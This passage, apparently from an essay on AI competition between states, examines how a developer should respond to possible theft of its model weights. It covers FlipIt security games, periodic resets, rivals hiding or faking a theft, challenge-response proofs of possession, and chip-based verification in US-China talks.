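FlipIt does not fit a theft that has already succeeded. In the game, a reset takes everything back from the attacker, but a thief keeps copied weights however often the developer resets its systems. FlipIt is meant for attackers who want lasting control, as opposed to "achieving a one-time mission" (van Dijk et al.), and copying a model is a one-time mission.

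Regular system resets also change when an attacker gives up. Suppose a thief needs 30 days of access to copy the weights slowly enough to escape notice, and the developer resets its systems every 10 days. The thief can keep what it has copied and come back for the rest, so it has to break in three times instead of once. That might deter a criminal gang, but a state that expects to gain a year of progress would probably pay for three break-ins. Resets therefore protect the next model better than the current one, and the developer can't learn from them whether it still has its lead.

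### How a rival might respond

The calculations so far use a fixed probability of theft, but a rival can observe the developer's policy and adapt to it. It may hide a theft, pretend to have committed one, or exploit an assumption it knows the developer is making.

A rival that has stolen a model will usually want to hide the theft, because a developer that found out would look for how the rival got in. Hiding it is easiest if the rival avoids visible uses of the model. Scher and Thiergart expect powerful AI to have visible effects once a country deploys it in its economy or armed forces, but they name AI research and cyber operations as two uses that outsiders may not detect. These are also among the uses most likely to threaten a developer's lead. The developer also has a reason to stay silent. Van Dijk and colleagues note that a defender may hide that it has spotted an intruder so that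 the intruder doesn't change its methods. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from silence on both sides that no theft occurred.

A rival might also pretend to have stolen the model. It could hint that it has the weights, or release a model trained to imitate the developer's answers. A developer that believed this might race needlessly, waste months looking for a spy among its staff, or make concessions in a negotiation. In the example, a developer with a secret model loses an extra 30 points if a false hint makes it switch from spending its lead to racing, but only 10 if it switches to the hedge. A developer that was already hedging might not change anything.

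The developer can ask a rival to prove that it has the weights. Cloud storage customers already use challenge-and-response tests to check that a company still holds their files, and a similar test could work for stolen weights. The developer would send a random number, and the rival would have to return a short code calculated from that number and the entire file, which it couldn't do without the weights. But a refusal wouldn't show whether the rival had the weights, since a rival that had them might not want to reveal which version it held.

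A developer's presumption can also make theft more attractive if rivals know about it. In the example, a theft adds 60 points of harm from losing ground if the developer spends its lead, but only 30 if it hedges. If the rival gains what the developer loses in this way, the theft is worth twice as much to the rival when the developer spends its lead. If the chance of theft is 26% when the developer hedges but 40% when everyone knows it will spend its lead, the expected loss is about 28 for hedging and 34 for spending. If the chance were 26% in both cases, spending would be slightly better.

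A publicly known rule for ending a slowdown has a similar problem. If the developer announces that it will speed up once the rival's models come within three months of its own, the rival has a reason to hold its best models back. A rule based on the rival's chips gives the rival a reason to build fewer data centres or hide them, but hiding a large data centre is harder than delaying a release. The developer could keep its rule private, but then the rule couldn't encourage the rival to slow down in return.

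### Verified access to each other's models

Rivals could reduce the uncertainty by letting each other examine their best models. Habryka guessed that it would be best if the major nations could all access one another's models, and Levin objected that sharing a model also hands over its abilities. As a compromise, another participant suggested letting each side ask the other's model a limited number of questions without receiving the weights. This would address most of Levin's objection if the limit were low enough to prevent distillation.

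Habryka replied that it is very hard to know whether the other side is providing its most powerful model or a deliberately weakened one. He thought the arrangement would bring much of the benefit he hoped for if somebody could solve this problem. When one participant mentioned OpenMined, a group working on outside access to AI systems, Habryka said he would have to think harder about it. His instinct was that the two sides would struggle to build confidence without leaking information.

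Inspectors could check that the model they test is the one in everyday use without seeing its weights. A protected area of a chip can calculate a digital fingerprint from each model's weights and code, and inspectors can compare the two fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart consider this solved in principle, but doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Matching fingerprints would also prove only that the two models are the same, and couldn't rule out a better model in another building.

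*Verification for International AI Governance* explains why this gap is hard to close. A country can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but it can prove it lacks one only by accounting for everything it might be hiding. If the rival shows a model as good as the developer's, the developer learns that the race is close, whether the rival got there by theft or research. If the rival shows a weaker model, the developer learns much less, because the rival may be hiding a stronger one. A country that has been exaggerating its strength also has a reason to refuse inspection, since inspectors might expose the bluff.

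Counting chips would help because a country has a limited number of them, and the more of their use inspectors can account for, the less is left for a secret project. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98% of their use, any hidden work would have to run on about 20,000. That would seriously restrict training a better model but would do little to prevent running a few copies of a stolen one. The same report describes proving that nobody has copied a set of data as extremely difficult, so a treaty could not reliably verify a country's promise that it holds no stolen weights.

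Even honest access might not calm a race. Levin expected companies to underestimate how close their competitors were to superintelligence, in which case learning the truth would alarm them. Habryka thought it was hard to predict whether people would underestimate or overestimate each other. He compared the situation to the COVID pandemic, when he thought people first underreacted and then massively overreacted.

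Governments are still far from such an arrangement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to hold talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access and verification could easily disrupt them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want modest talks that leave access to American models off the agenda, but the think tank IFP recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures. That is a good hedge, because preparation commits neither country to an agreement and full-scale verification would take at least a year of serious work.

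An agreement on how countries use their chips would be easier to verify than one on which models they hold. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the two countries check a narrow set of claims, such as whether a training run uses the agreed code and data, while keeping their weights and other secrets private. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. If both countries limited large training runs and could check each other's chips, a stolen model would still be dangerous, but the rival would find it much harder to build a better one. The developer could then slow down without knowing whether its model had been stolen. Such a deal would work worst if the rival had both a stolen model and many chips that inspectors never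 found.
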